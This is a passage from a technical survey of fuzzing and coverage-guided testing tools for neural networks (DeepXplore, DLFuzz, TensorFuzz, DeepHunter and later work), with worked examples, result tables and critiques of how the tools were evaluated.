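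|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| After one step | 0.671 | 0.329 | 0.471 | 0.129 |
| After two steps | 0.828 | 0.146 | 0.602 | −0.080 |

After one step, both networks still classify the image as c. Their scores now differ, so the slopes of σ differ too, and the new gradient is about (0.224, −0.261). The second step moves the image to roughly (0.83, 0.15), which A classifies as c and B does not. The search does not require the correct label because it starts from the class on which the networks agreed.

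If the tester allows only changes in lighting, both pixels must change by the same amount. From this seed, the image is always (v, v) for some brightness v, and both networks score it 3v − 1.2, so they never disagree. From a seed of (0.6, 0.4), the search can still find a disagreement under the same restriction. A scores that seed 0.4 and B scores it 0.2, and darkening both pixels by 0.1 lowers the scores to 0.1 and −0.1. Whether a constrained search succeeds can therefore depend on the seed as well as on the networks.

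### Constraints on the changes

Following the plain gradient usually changes each pixel differently, which would look like noise rather than anything a camera might record. Pei and colleagues wanted realistic changes but found most such requirements hard to write into J, so they applied them as rules for editing the gradient before each step.

DeepXplore uses three rules for changing images. The lighting rule brightens or darkens all pixels by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient's average. The occlusion rule imitates an object blocking part of the lens by keeping the gradient inside one small rectangle, which can be anywhere in the image, and setting it to zero elsewhere. The third rule imitates dirt on the lens with several tiny squares in which pixels can only become darker.

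These rules discard much of the gradient. A handwritten digit in MNIST has 28 × 28 pixels, so its gradient contains 784 numbers, but the lighting rule uses only the sign of their average. It also limits the search to images that differ from the seed only in brightness. Pei and colleagues still used only the lighting rule in nearly all their image experiments, including the main count of disagreements.

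Inputs to the malware detectors needed different rules, since an arbitrary change could stop the file from working. For Android apps, each input feature records whether the app has some property, such as a permission or a call to a particular function. DeepXplore changes only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs, so the program's code stays the same. It only adds features, because an app that loses a permission might no longer work. It switches manifest features with a positive gradient from 0 to 1, for instance by declaring that the app uses Bluetooth. For PDF files, Pei and colleagues followed limits on each feature from earlier work on evading PDF malware detectors.

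Many realistic changes do not fit this method. In a later version of the paper, Pei and colleagues give snow and rain as examples, because it is hard to calculate how a network's output depends on the weather in a photograph. They suggest training a separate network to imitate such changes, so that the search could follow gradients through that network too. They also stress that the search is local, so it may miss a disagreement that another path would have reached.

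### Yield, time and coverage

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks, using 2,000 seeds per task. They found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. In a separate experiment, they measured how much time and how many seeds DeepXplore needed to reach 100% neuron coverage. The table gives the range across the three networks for each task.

| Task | Disagreements per network | Time to full coverage (seconds) | Seeds for full coverage |
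|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827–1,968 | 6.6–7.6 | 9 |
| General photographs | 1,969–1,996 | 42.7–45.3 | 35 |
| Steering a car | 1,720–1,930 | 9.8–12.3 | 12 |
| PDF malware | 789–1,253 | 23.2–31.1 | 6 |
| Android malware | 2,000 | 152.9–196.4 | 16 |

For almost every seed, a permitted change made the photograph classifiers or the Android detectors disagree among themselves. That is a high yield for a search without labels. However, Pei and colleagues go too far in counting every disagreement as an error by the network they list it under, since one of the other networks may be at fault. They warn against judging tests for vision tasks by their number, because many slightly different images can expose the same fault.

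The times for full coverage depend on two choices that made it easier to reach. Pei and colleagues left fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, out of the coverage score for the digit, photograph and driving networks because some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate. Their standard threshold of 0 also makes coverage much easier to achieve than the stricter 0.75 they used elsewhere.

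Pei and colleagues state that DeepXplore found an incorrect behaviour within one second on average, on an ordinary laptop. Most of their timings fit this claim, but for the Android detectors DeepXplore took at least 5.8 seconds to find the first disagreement at every setting they tried. The claim may reflect how quickly it found further disagreements, since they report that the first one from a seed was by far the hardest to find.

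They then compared DeepXplore's images with the same number of randomly chosen test images and adversarial examples, using sets equal in size to 1% of each test set. DeepXplore's images covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the random ones and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones. This is to be expected, because J rewards the activation of new neurons and neither of the other methods does. The comparison shows that gradients can raise neuron coverage, but it doesn't test whether higher coverage leads to finding more faults.

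### Networks that are nearly identical

Differential testing is most useful when the systems differ enough to make different mistakes. To learn how much two networks have to differ, Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1, their smallest digit classifier, on all 60,000 training images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then made variants by changing the number of training images, epochs or filters in each convolutional layer. A filter is a small set of weights that the layer applies at every position in the image.

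For each variant, they counted how many rounds DeepXplore needed to find a disagreement with the original network, averaged over 100 seeds. They gave up after 1,000 rounds.

| What differed | Size of the difference | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1 | none found in 1,000 |
| | 100 | 616 |
| | 1,000 | 504 |
| | 10,000 | 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1 | 70 |
| | 2 | 54 |
| | 3 | 33 |
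| | 4 | 19 |
| Training epochs | 5 | 454 |
| | 10 | 434 |
| | 20 | 349 |
| | 40 | 210 |

DeepXplore found disagreements far more easily between networks that differed by one filter per layer than between networks that differed by 10,000 training images. The likely reason is how the networks were initialised. Training starts from random weights, and DeepXplore found no disagreement when Pei and colleagues changed nothing between two networks, so the two probably started from the same random weights and ended up identical or nearly so. Removing one image out of 60,000 would hardly change the trained weights, whereas an extra filter changes the shape of the network and may give it quite different weights throughout.

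The two-pixel example shows why similar networks are hard for the method itself. Suppose B's score were 1.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ − 1.2, almost the same as A's. At the seed (0.5, 0.5), both scores are still 0.3, but the gradient of J is now 0.244 · (0.1, −0.1), a tenth of its previous size. The first step is therefore a tenth as long, and it raises B's score slightly instead of lowering it. When two networks respond to the image in nearly the same way, the gradient terms for raising one probability and lowering the other almost cancel out, and the remaining gradient may not point towards a disagreement.

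This limitation is a problem for a developer checking whether a small update has broken something, because the natural comparison is between the old and new versions, and DeepXplore may be slow on such a pair. Pei and colleagues consider the problem minor because developers often have several quite different networks for one task.

### DLFuzz: one network before and after a change

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for a second network, which not every developer has, by comparing a network's prediction on an altered image with its prediction on the original. Guo and colleagues call this differential fuzzing, although it relies on a metamorphic relation, that an invisible change should not alter the label.

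The search maximises an objective with two parts. The first is the total probability of the k labels that rank just below the current label, c, minus the probability of c. Raising this difference pushes the image towards those k labels. The second part is λ times the total activation of m chosen neurons. By default, k is 4 and m is 10.

For each original image, DLFuzz keeps a list of seeds that at first contains only that image. It takes a seed from the list, calculates the gradient of the objective once, and uses it to alter the image three times in a row. After each alteration, it checks the network's label, the neuron coverage and the distance from the original image. If the altered image raises coverage enough and is still close to the original, it joins the seed list. The required gain in coverage falls over time, since new neurons become harder to cover. If the label changes, DLFuzz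 saves the image as an error and stops altering that seed.

The seed list makes DLFuzz more like a conventional fuzzer than DeepXplore is. DeepXplore follows one path from each seed and stops at the first disagreement. DLFuzz can return to several intermediate images and follow a new gradient from each, so one original image can produce many errors.

The printed listing of the algorithm reverses the success test, so it saves an altered image when the new label equals c. Guo and colleagues clearly meant the opposite, because their text says that the search from a seed ends when the label differs. The listing also takes c from the current seed rather than from the original image. A misclassified image can join the seed list if it raises coverage, and a later change from the wrong label back to the right one would then count as another error. An implementation should compare every new label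 with the original image's label.

Guo and colleagues propose four rules for choosing the m neurons:

- neurons that past tests activated often;
- neurons that past tests activated rarely;
- neurons with the largest weights, on the assumption that these have more influence on other neurons;
- neurons whose activation is close to the threshold, because a small change can move them across it.

They based the first two rules on ordinary software, where they say code that runs very often or very rarely is more likely to contain defects. In their tests the four rules performed similarly, but the one for often-activated neurons did slightly better, so they made it the default. It is an odd choice for raising coverage, because a neuron that past tests have activated already counts as covered. Activating it again adds nothing to the score, so the rule can help only if other neurons switch on as a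 side effect.

### Was the comparison with DeepXplore fair?

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three digit classifiers and three photograph classifiers from the DeepXplore experiments, using 20 random images per network. DLFuzz achieved 2.86% higher neuron coverage on average and found 135% to 585% more errors. On VGG-16, for example, DLFuzz produced 89 misclassified images, while DeepXplore produced 13 images on which the networks disagreed.

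Much of that advantage in numbers may come from when each tool stops. On the digit classifiers, DeepXplore produced 20 disagreements from 20 images, the most it can find in one pass, because it stops working on each seed image after its first success. DLFuzz found 47 and 54 errors on two of the same classifiers, but some were further variations of an image that had already produced an error. The totals do not show how many different mistakes either tool found.

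DLFuzz was also faster per error on five of the six networks. It took about 0.6 seconds on the digit classifiers, against 0.71 for DeepXplore, and about 3.5 seconds on the two VGG classifiers, against 10.5. On ResNet50, however, it took 16.7 seconds, 59% longer than DeepXplore's 10.5. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to choosing neurons from the network's roughly 94,000. Their overall saving of 20% is the average of the six percentage changes, so it doesn't show how much slower DLFuzz was on ResNet50, the largest network.

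DeepXplore's 10.5 seconds is surprisingly long, because Pei and colleagues needed only about one second to find a first disagreement between the same photograph classifiers at their best step size. Both teams used an Nvidia GTX 1070 graphics processor. Guo and colleagues may have used slower settings or included more work in the timing. Either would make DLFuzz's advantage on the VGG classifiers hard to interpret.

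The activation threshold could also affect the coverage comparison. The example commands on turned2670's GitHub page for *DLFuzz* set it to 0.25 for photographs and 0.5 for digits. DeepXplore's main experiments used 0, at which more neurons count as active. A gain of a few per cent at one threshold might be larger or smaller at another.

Guo and colleagues most emphasized that DLFuzz made smaller changes, by 90% on average. They measured size by L2 distance, which is calculated from the squares of the changes to all the pixels. On photographs, the average distance was 0.08 for DeepXplore and between 0.01 and 0.017 for DLFuzz. On digits, it was 8.26 for DeepXplore and about 0.27 or 0.28 for DLFuzz in the two results with matching counts. The DLFuzz distances on digits are well above the limit of 0.02 that Guo and colleagues describe, probably because their algorithm applies the limit when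 adding images to the seed list, not when counting errors.

I do not think this comparison shows much about which tool is better, because the two oracles have different requirements for the altered image. DLFuzz has to keep the change small because its oracle depends on the original label still being correct. DeepXplore gives the same altered image to every network, and that image must have one right answer, though not necessarily the original label. Pei and colleagues wanted visible changes, such as darker scenes and blocked lenses.

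L2 distance also penalises changes in lighting. On a 28 × 28 image of a digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 leaves the digit just as easy to read but gives a plain L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of only 1.

Even without a lighting constraint, DeepXplore would tend to make larger changes. In the two-pixel example, it moved the image a distance of 0.48 before B's answer changed. The shortest route to B's boundary, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.44, 0.38), is only 0.13 long, and A's answer would still be c there. DeepXplore took a longer route because its objective also rewards making A more confident. An objective like DLFuzz's, which depends only on B, would lead straight towards the boundary.

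Small changes have the advantage that the tester can trust the original label. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 of DLFuzz's misclassified images by hand and found none that had become a picture of something else. DeepXplore's larger changes are more likely to produce an image with no clear correct label.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports a test of this risk on classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers, with 500 seeds from each dataset. The test used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns what ordinary images in a dataset look like, to check whether the altered images were valid. On the digit classifiers, more than 90% of DeepXplore's images were invalid under one constraint, but less than 1% were invalid under the constraint that blacks out small patches. On the house-number classifiers, DeepXplore's blackout and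 occlusion constraints produced more invalid images on average than its lighting constraint. The share of DLFuzz's images that were invalid was 36% to 46% for three digit classifiers, less than 1% for a fourth, and 9% to 20% for the house-number classifiers.

The figures for DLFuzz and the check by hand seem to conflict because they measure different things. A person judges whether the digit is still recognisable, while the autoencoder measures how closely the image resembles its training data. A legible 7 with faint noise over it could pass the first check and fail the second. The person's judgement is more relevant to deciding whether a wrong label is a genuine error, and the autoencoder is more useful for judging whether the network would meet such an image in practice.

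### Which neurons to choose

*Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) compares the neuron-selection rules more fairly. Every rule had the same time and the same average limit on L2 distance, 0.05, and chose ten neurons at a time. The experiment used labelled images and one network at a time, so it tested DeepXplore's selection of uncovered neurons rather than its search for disagreements. The search loop shared by all the rules followed only the gradients of the chosen neurons, without the terms that push an image towards a wrong label.

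Lee and colleagues searched for ten minutes from each of 20 images of digits and for an hour from each of 10 photographs. They counted both misclassified images and distinct errors. Two misclassified images count as distinct errors only if they come from different originals or receive different wrong labels. The table gives the average number of misclassified images per original, and then the total number of distinct errors, for searches guided by neuron coverage.

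| Neurons chosen | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 192 / 38 | 225 / 39 | 1,135 / 56 | 713 / 10 |
| Uncovered (DeepXplore) | 30 / 26 | 39 / 37 | 695 / 25 | 659 / 10 |
| Often activated (DLFuzz) | 542 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 4,713 / 9 | 598 / 8 |
| Three DLFuzz rules in turn | 424 / 33 | 184 / 45 | 2,131 / 100 | 1,095 / 11 |
| Adapt | 951 / 73 | 3,975 / 109 | 5,301 / 265 | 1,925 / 15 |

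The number of misclassified images can be a misleading measure of how many distinct errors a method finds. On LeNet-4, DLFuzz's default rule for choosing neurons produced 18 times as many misclassified images as DeepXplore's rule, but it found only 3 distinct errors, while DeepXplore's found 26. Lee and colleagues explain that DLFuzz's rule keeps choosing the same highly active neurons, so it generates many nearly identical images. Using three of DLFuzz's rules in turn avoided most of this repetition and found more distinct errors than DeepXplore's rule on all four networks.

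Choosing neurons at random also found at least as many distinct errors as DeepXplore's rule on every network. One possible reason is that fully inactive ReLU neurons have no gradient to follow. A random choice includes neurons that are already active, and raising their activation can at least change the image.

Adapt, Lee and colleagues' own tool, changes its rule for choosing neurons as the search runs. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as its position in the network, the size of its weights and how often tests have activated it. A rule assigns a number to each feature. Adapt scores each neuron by adding the numbers for the features it has, then chooses the ten neurons with the highest scores. It first tries 100 random rules. It then selects those that covered the most neurons, mixes the numbers from pairs of them, adds a little random noise and tries the resulting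 rules.

Adapt found the most distinct errors on all four networks, although its lead on ResNet-50 was small. On both digit classifiers, it adjusted its rules to avoid the neurons that tests activated most often, which DLFuzz chooses by default. It favoured neurons in the last quarter of the layers on the digit classifiers and ResNet-50, but avoided them on VGG-19, where those layers include the fully connected ones. A fixed rule that works on one design can therefore work poorly on another.

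## Fuzzing with random mutations and coverage feedback

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter change an image at random, run the network, and use coverage to decide which of the altered images to change again, much as AFL does with ordinary programs. This usually takes more runs than using gradients to calculate the change, as DeepXplore and DLFuzz do, but it can also find faults that no gradient points towards.

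### The parts of TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow wrote TensorFuzz for networks built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Its loop consists of an input chooser, a mutator, an objective function and a coverage check. TensorFuzz requires images to have the right size and range of pixel values, and text to contain only characters that occur in the training data, whereas AFL treats inputs as arbitrary bytes.

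The input chooser picks the next member of the corpus to alter. Picking uniformly at random worked acceptably, but Odena and Goodfellow found it faster to favour recent additions, which they expected to lead to new coverage more often. If input k joined the corpus at time tₖ, its probability at time t is:

p(k) = e^(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t)

For three inputs added at times 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. The current time t cancels out of the fraction, so an input's chance of being picked falls only when newer inputs are added. If one input is added per unit of time, the five newest receive more than 99% of the picks.

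For images, the mutator adds white noise, an independent random amount for each pixel. The tester sets the variance of the noise and can also limit how much any pixel may differ from its value in the original seed. Because the limit is measured from the seed rather than the latest version, a long chain of small changes cannot turn the image into a different picture. For text, the mutator deletes, inserts or replaces one random character.

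The network then returns one set of numbers for the coverage check and another for the objective function, which flags whatever the tester is looking for. This could be a not-a-number value, or an input that a quantised copy of the network (one that stores its numbers with fewer bits) labels differently. In the 2019 conference version, Odena and Goodfellow, with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, extended the idea to property-based testing, in which the tester states a property that a function should have and the fuzzer looks for inputs that break it.

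TensorFuzz runs mutated inputs in batches because graphics processors can handle many at once. Some networks give slightly different results when run twice on the same input, and TensorFuzz does not correct for this. If the second run looks like new coverage, the same input enters the corpus twice.

### Coverage as distance

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a coverage check that was fast, hard to exhaust and suitable for any network design. The MC/DC-style criteria, for example, had no obvious extension to attention, the mechanism Transformer language models rely on. TensorFuzz instead stores a vector of activations for every input in the corpus. A new input counts as new coverage if its vector is more than a distance L from every stored vector.

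Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, L is 1, and the corpus holds one seed with the vector (0, 0). Three mutated inputs arrive in turn:

| New vector | Nearest stored vector | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | dropped |
| (0.6, 0.9) | (0, 0) | 1.08 | kept |
| (1.5, 1.7) | (0.6, 0.9) | 1.20 | kept |

With L = 0.4, the fuzzer would keep all three. If L is close to zero, almost every altered input counts as new, so the corpus fills with near-copies and coverage no longer guides the search. With L = 2, the fuzzer would drop (0.6, 0.9). The third vector is 2.27 from (0, 0), far enough to count as new, but if its input was a mutation of the second input, the fuzzer would never have produced it. When L is too large, the fuzzer discards intermediate inputs and keeps starting again from the seeds.

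Distances between vectors grow with the scale of the activations, as NLC does, so the tester has to tune L again for each network.

A distance check is much harder to exhaust than neuron coverage. If a digit classifier's ten scores could each take any value from 0 to 10, at least ten billion score vectors could all be more than 1 apart, though the network could not produce all of them. Like NLC, however, a distance check has no known maximum.

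The tester also chooses which activations to store. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results with only the logits, the scores that the last layer produces before the network turns them into probabilities, or with the layer before them. The check then needs little computation, but it treats two inputs as the same if they lead to similar scores, even when their activations elsewhere in the network differ. With logits alone, coverage therefore reflects variety in the outputs more than variety in the network's internal activity.

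Comparing each new vector with every stored one would become slow as the corpus grew, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search from the FLANN library. This search can miss the closest vector and return one further away, so the fuzzer may keep an input that is not new. Odena and Goodfellow suggest that a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, a compact structure that checks only whether any stored vector is within range, might be faster, though it would sometimes reject an input that is new.

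### Faults with no gradient to follow

A gradient search requires a quantity that changes smoothly as the input gets closer to causing the fault. Odena and Goodfellow saw no straightforward way to define one for not-a-number (NaN) values, because no ordinary output is closer to NaN than any other.

For example, a classifier might calculate its probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, without the usual safeguard against large scores. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest finite number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so e⁸⁸ fits but e⁸⁹ becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives a not-a-number value. When the top score is 88 and the others are near zero, the output is an ordinary probability of almost exactly 1. Its gradient is practically zero, and nothing in the output shows how close the network is to failing.

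A tester who already suspected this calculation could use a gradient search to raise the largest score. TensorFuzz can reach high scores without being given that goal. If it stores the logits, an input with unusually high scores is likely to be far from the stored vectors, so the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and can alter it to reach even higher scores. However, the fuzzer puts just as much effort into other unusual combinations of logits.

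### DeepHunter's image changes

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) replaced plain noise with eight kinds of change that a camera or its surroundings might cause. Four alter pixel values by changing the contrast or brightness, or by adding blur or noise. The other four are affine transformations, which move the pixels by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the image.

DeepHunter relies on the same oracle as DLFuzz, so mutations must not alter what the image shows. Xie and colleagues assumed that a single transformation with moderate parameters is safe, but that a series may not be. For example, many small rotations in a row could turn a 6 into a 9. DeepHunter therefore allows at most one affine transformation in the history of each image.

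Pixel values can be changed repeatedly within a limit set by two parameters, α and β, both between 0 and 1. If the share of changed pixels is below α, those pixels can change by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must stay within β × 255 of its earlier value, where 255 is the full range from black to white. A fuzzing module from MindSpore (2019), Huawei's machine-learning framework, cites DeepHunter as its basis and uses α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. On a 28 × 28 image of a digit, these settings would let up to 15 pixels change by any amount, or any number of pixels change by less than 51.

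But MindSpore's code has the comparison backwards. It accepts any change when more than 2% of the pixels differ and applies the limit of 51 only when fewer do. Almost any heavily altered image would pass, so a tester using it could not assume that the original labels still held.

Even a correct version is only a rough substitute for having a person look at the image. Changing fifteen pixels could be enough to close the open top of a 4, although random noise is unlikely to form a line that neat.

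Rotation moves the pixels, so comparing a rotated image with the original pixel by pixel is meaningless. DeepHunter therefore compares later versions with a reference image that has had the same rotation. The printed algorithm, however, runs the comparison before it updates the reference, so it would compare a newly rotated image with an unrotated one and reject many harmless rotations. An implementation should update the reference first.

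### Batches of images

DeepHunter's corpus consists of batches rather than single images. In the experiments on digits and on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 correctly classified images in ten batches of 100. DeepHunter selects a batch, samples images from it and makes several altered copies of each. It saves misclassified copies as failed tests and puts the rest in a new batch. If the new batch raises coverage, DeepHunter adds the whole batch to the corpus, including any images that added no coverage.

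The number of copies depends on how much room an image has left for further change, which Xie and colleagues call its mutation potential:

mutation potential = β × 255 × number of pixels − total change so far

With β = 0.2, an unaltered 28 × 28 image has a potential of 39,984. If DeepHunter brightens every pixel by 20, the total change is 15,680 and 61% of the potential remains. DeepHunter makes more copies of images with more potential, because further changes to them are more likely to stay within the limit.

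The tester can choose among six coverage criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, top-k neuron coverage and bottom-k coverage. Xie and colleagues added the last, which is the share of neurons that are ever among the k least active in their layer. DeepHunter also sorts neuron values into buckets and ignores images whose values all fall into buckets that earlier images have reached. Without this step, tiny differences would fill the corpus with near-copies, as they do in TensorFuzz when L is too small.

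### Which seed to alter next

TensorFuzz favours the newest inputs, while DeepHunter favours those it has used least. A new batch starts with a selection probability of 1, which falls steadily each time DeepHunter uses the batch until it reaches a minimum:

P(B) = 1 − f(B)/γ, but never less than p_min

Here f(B) is the number of times DeepHunter has already used the batch, and γ controls how quickly the probability falls. If γ is 20 and p_min is 0.2, a batch used five times has a probability of 0.75, and one used 16 or more times has a probability of 0.2.

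In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues compared rules for choosing seeds inside DeepHunter. Each rule ran for 2,000 rounds on the digit classifier LeNet-4, guided by neuron coverage. The rule based on frequency of use found 2,096 errors, and a uniform random choice found 2,030. TensorFuzz's rule found only 680, and a similar rule from DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks, found 677. The DeepHunter abstract in the programme of ISSTA 2019, a software-testing conference, gives the general conclusion that diversity matters more than recency in choosing seeds.

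The uniform choice did almost as well as DeepHunter's formula, so most of the benefit seems to come from not concentrating on the newest inputs. This conflicts with Odena and Goodfellow's experience that favouring recent inputs was faster. DeepHunter's limits on change may explain the difference, because a rule that keeps altering the latest version soon produces images with little mutation potential left. TensorFuzz can run without such limits. The comparison also counted all errors, including similar ones from the same seed.

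In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) measured what share of the original seeds led to at least one misclassified image. They tested three selection rules with seven coverage criteria on all the correctly classified test images from four datasets, which gave 84 set-ups. On average, 6.99% of the seeds produced an error under TensorFuzz's rule and 64.61% under DeepHunter's.

Another account of TensorFuzz's input chooser differs from the 2018 formula. In that account, the chooser pools the five newest inputs with one drawn at random from the whole corpus, then picks one of the six with equal probability. This gives older inputs nearly a sixth of the picks, instead of less than 1%, but most seeds still went unused.

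DeepHunter's rule counts how often the fuzzer has used each altered image, so a productive seed can still take up much of the effort through its many descendants. Vekariya and colleagues prevented this with a rule called Equalized Sampling, which stops using a seed and all its descendants after about 100 mutations. The share of productive seeds rose to 77.58%. The increase is useful to developers who want to know which test images are fragile, but it does not show that the rule finds more kinds of fault.

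Other schedulers mix these approaches. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), DeepController takes into account whether a seed raised coverage, how often the fuzzer has chosen it and when it joined the corpus.

### How far DeepHunter raised coverage

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each of the six criteria on seven networks, from the small digit classifier LeNet-1 to the photograph classifier ResNet-50. The table gives the average coverage of the initial seeds and of the tests after fuzzing.

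| Criterion that guided the fuzzer | Initial seeds | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| Top-k neuron | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| Bottom-k neuron | 28.2% | 32.2% |

Coverage increased the most for the k-multisection measure, which counts many small changes. Boundary and strong activation coverage started near zero, as is usual for unaltered test images.

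Xie and colleagues concluded that guidance significantly boosts coverage, but this comparison cannot show this because it compares the fuzzer's tests with its starting seeds. Any large set of altered images would probably raise coverage somewhat. A fair test would run the same mutations for the same time without the guidance.

On ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs, neuron coverage rose from 7.5% to 10.8%, but no batch after the 24th raised it further. DeepHunter then stopped adding to the corpus, so every new image was a single change away from one already there. It found no errors in that run, compared with between 6,100 and 7,900 on the same network with the other five criteria.

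### Faster fuzzing

The choice of coverage criterion also affects how long fuzzing takes. Vekariya and colleagues found that 15,000 rounds took more than 52 hours on average with k-multisection coverage, about 19 hours with neuron coverage, and 128 minutes with latent space class dispersion. The last criterion uses the average activations of each class in the training data as the centre of that class, and keeps an altered image if it is further from the centre of its true class than its parent was. It resembles TensorFuzz's distance check but needs only one stored vector per class. It also raised the other coverage scores about as much as the slower criteria did.

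Zhang and Sui (2026) sped up the fuzzing loop in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*. They rewrote seed selection, mutation and coverage tracking so that each step works on a whole batch at once. Each item in the batch has its own specification, which gives the allowed range for each pixel and the label that the network must keep.

Their adaptive scaling sets the size of a change to a fraction, s, of the allowed range. If one input value can vary over a range of 1, another over a range of 0.02, and s is 0.1, scaling each value separately gives steps of 0.1 and 0.002. Using the average range gives both a step of 0.051, which is more than twice the second value's entire range. Scaling each value separately should therefore help most when the ranges differ widely.

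Zhang and Sui tested six image classifiers on more than 400 specifications. They wrote a baseline fuzzer that altered one input at a time by a fixed amount. The table compares it with the batch fuzzer that scales each pixel separately. A violation is an altered image that stays within the allowed ranges but receives the wrong label.

| Images | Inputs per second, baseline / batch | Violations, baseline / batch | Neuron coverage, baseline / batch |
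|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 / 417.9 | 19,229 / 75,208 | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 / 524.0 | 14,562 / 61,527 | 57% / 64% |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 / 430.7 | 16,890 / 25,274 | 59% / 70% |

The batch fuzzer found more violations than the baseline in far less time. It had 60 seconds for all of a network's specifications together, while the baseline had 60 seconds for each specification, which came to more than three hours for TinyImageNet. On the traffic-sign networks, the batch fuzzer found about four times as many violations, even though both fuzzers reached full neuron coverage. Zhang and Sui attribute the gain mainly to speed.

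Adaptive scaling contributed much less. Separate steps yielded 2% to 9% more violations than the average step. On TinyImageNet, they yielded 27% more at s = 0.01 and 38% more at s = 0.05, but 16% fewer at s = 0.3.

The speed-up is over a fuzzer that runs one input at a time, not over the older tools. Zhang and Sui present this baseline as the method underlying DeepHunter, but DeepHunter already ran the network on batches in 2018, as did TensorFuzz. The violation counts also include much repetition. There were at most 45 traffic-sign specifications, so the 75,208 violations average more than 1,600 per specification. The fuzzer removes only exact duplicates, and it gives a seed ten times as much weight for causing a violation as for activating a new neuron, so it keeps returning to images that have already produced errors.

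### Gradient search and random mutation compared

Zhang and Sui's fuzzer is partly a gradient search, since it chooses gradient steps for half of its mutations and random changes for the rest. The two methods have different requirements:

| | Gradient search | Random mutation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | weights, to calculate input gradients | outputs and some activations |
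| Goal | a quantity that changes smoothly with the input | any check on the output |
| Changes to the input | those that a gradient can guide | any that the tester can program |
| Number of runs | usually few, each with an extra backward calculation | usually many, forward only |

The difference in runs comes from the number of pixels. A gradient shows how to change all 784 pixels of a digit at once. A random change of the same total size typically moves the image only about 1/28 as far in that direction, because √784 is 28, and half the time it moves the wrong way. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the fraction is about 1/388. White noise is therefore a slow way to optimise a smooth objective. But rotation and brightness each have only one setting to vary, so a few random tries can cover most of the range.

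Some systems have no usable end-to-end gradient. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with an ordinary program. For example, the network might read the digits of a Sudoku and the program might then apply the rules. They took the feedback rules from five older fuzzers, including TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and DLFuzz, and gave each the same mutations and 256 runs per input. TensorFuzz's rule did best of the five, and the systems gave wrong answers on 6.06% of its altered inputs. Wen and colleagues' own fuzzer, which combines five signals, reached 16.17%.

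Most of that gain came from one signal, the gap between the best wrong answer's score and the right answer's score. Used alone, it gave an average of 15.1% across the nine combinations of system and task. This signal does not measure coverage, and it is close to what DLFuzz's gradient search is designed to increase. A fuzzer that can read the scores can therefore search for wrong answers without gradients, by making random changes and continuing from those that bring a wrong answer closest to outscoring the right one.

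## The kinds of fault the tools found

A fuzzer for ordinary software mostly finds crashes. The tools for neural networks have found a wider range of faults: wrong predictions, numerical failures, labels that change when an engineer compresses the network, and unwanted text. An engineer can fix some of these by correcting a line of code, but most don't come from a faulty line.

### Wrong and inconsistent predictions

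In DeepXplore's best-known find, a driving network steered towards the guardrail when a photograph of a bend was darkened. The network was based on DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that computes a steering angle directly from the view through the windscreen. Pei and colleagues trained three versions on footage from Udacity's self-driving car challenge, which records what a human driver did at each moment. The networks' mean squared errors on 5,614 ordinary test frames were between 0.0004 and 0.0009, so the average error did not reveal the fault. The test used still photographs, so it does not show whether a real car would correct the mistake or repeat it when it took another picture a fraction of a second later.

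In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) looked for the same kind of error using a single driving network. They blurred and sheared road photographs and added artificial rain and fog, favouring changes that activated more neurons. A network fails if it steers very differently on the altered photograph, since the road is the same. That rule is more reliable for fog than for shearing, which changes where the road appears to go. Xie and colleagues credit DeepXplore and DeepTest with finding thousands of inputs that trigger errors.

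The malware detectors failed on changes that an attacker might make on purpose. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, DeepXplore added entries to a malicious Android app's manifest, including one for Bluetooth, and the detector then marked the app as benign. Another malicious app was marked as benign after additions that included permission to make phone calls. The modified apps don't need to be relabeled, because their malicious code is unchanged.

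The PDF examples are less direct because the search changed the detector's summary of a file rather than the file itself. One malicious file passed as benign after the search raised its "size" feature from 1 to 34 and its count of actions from 0 to 21. An attacker would still have to build a working PDF that matches those numbers.

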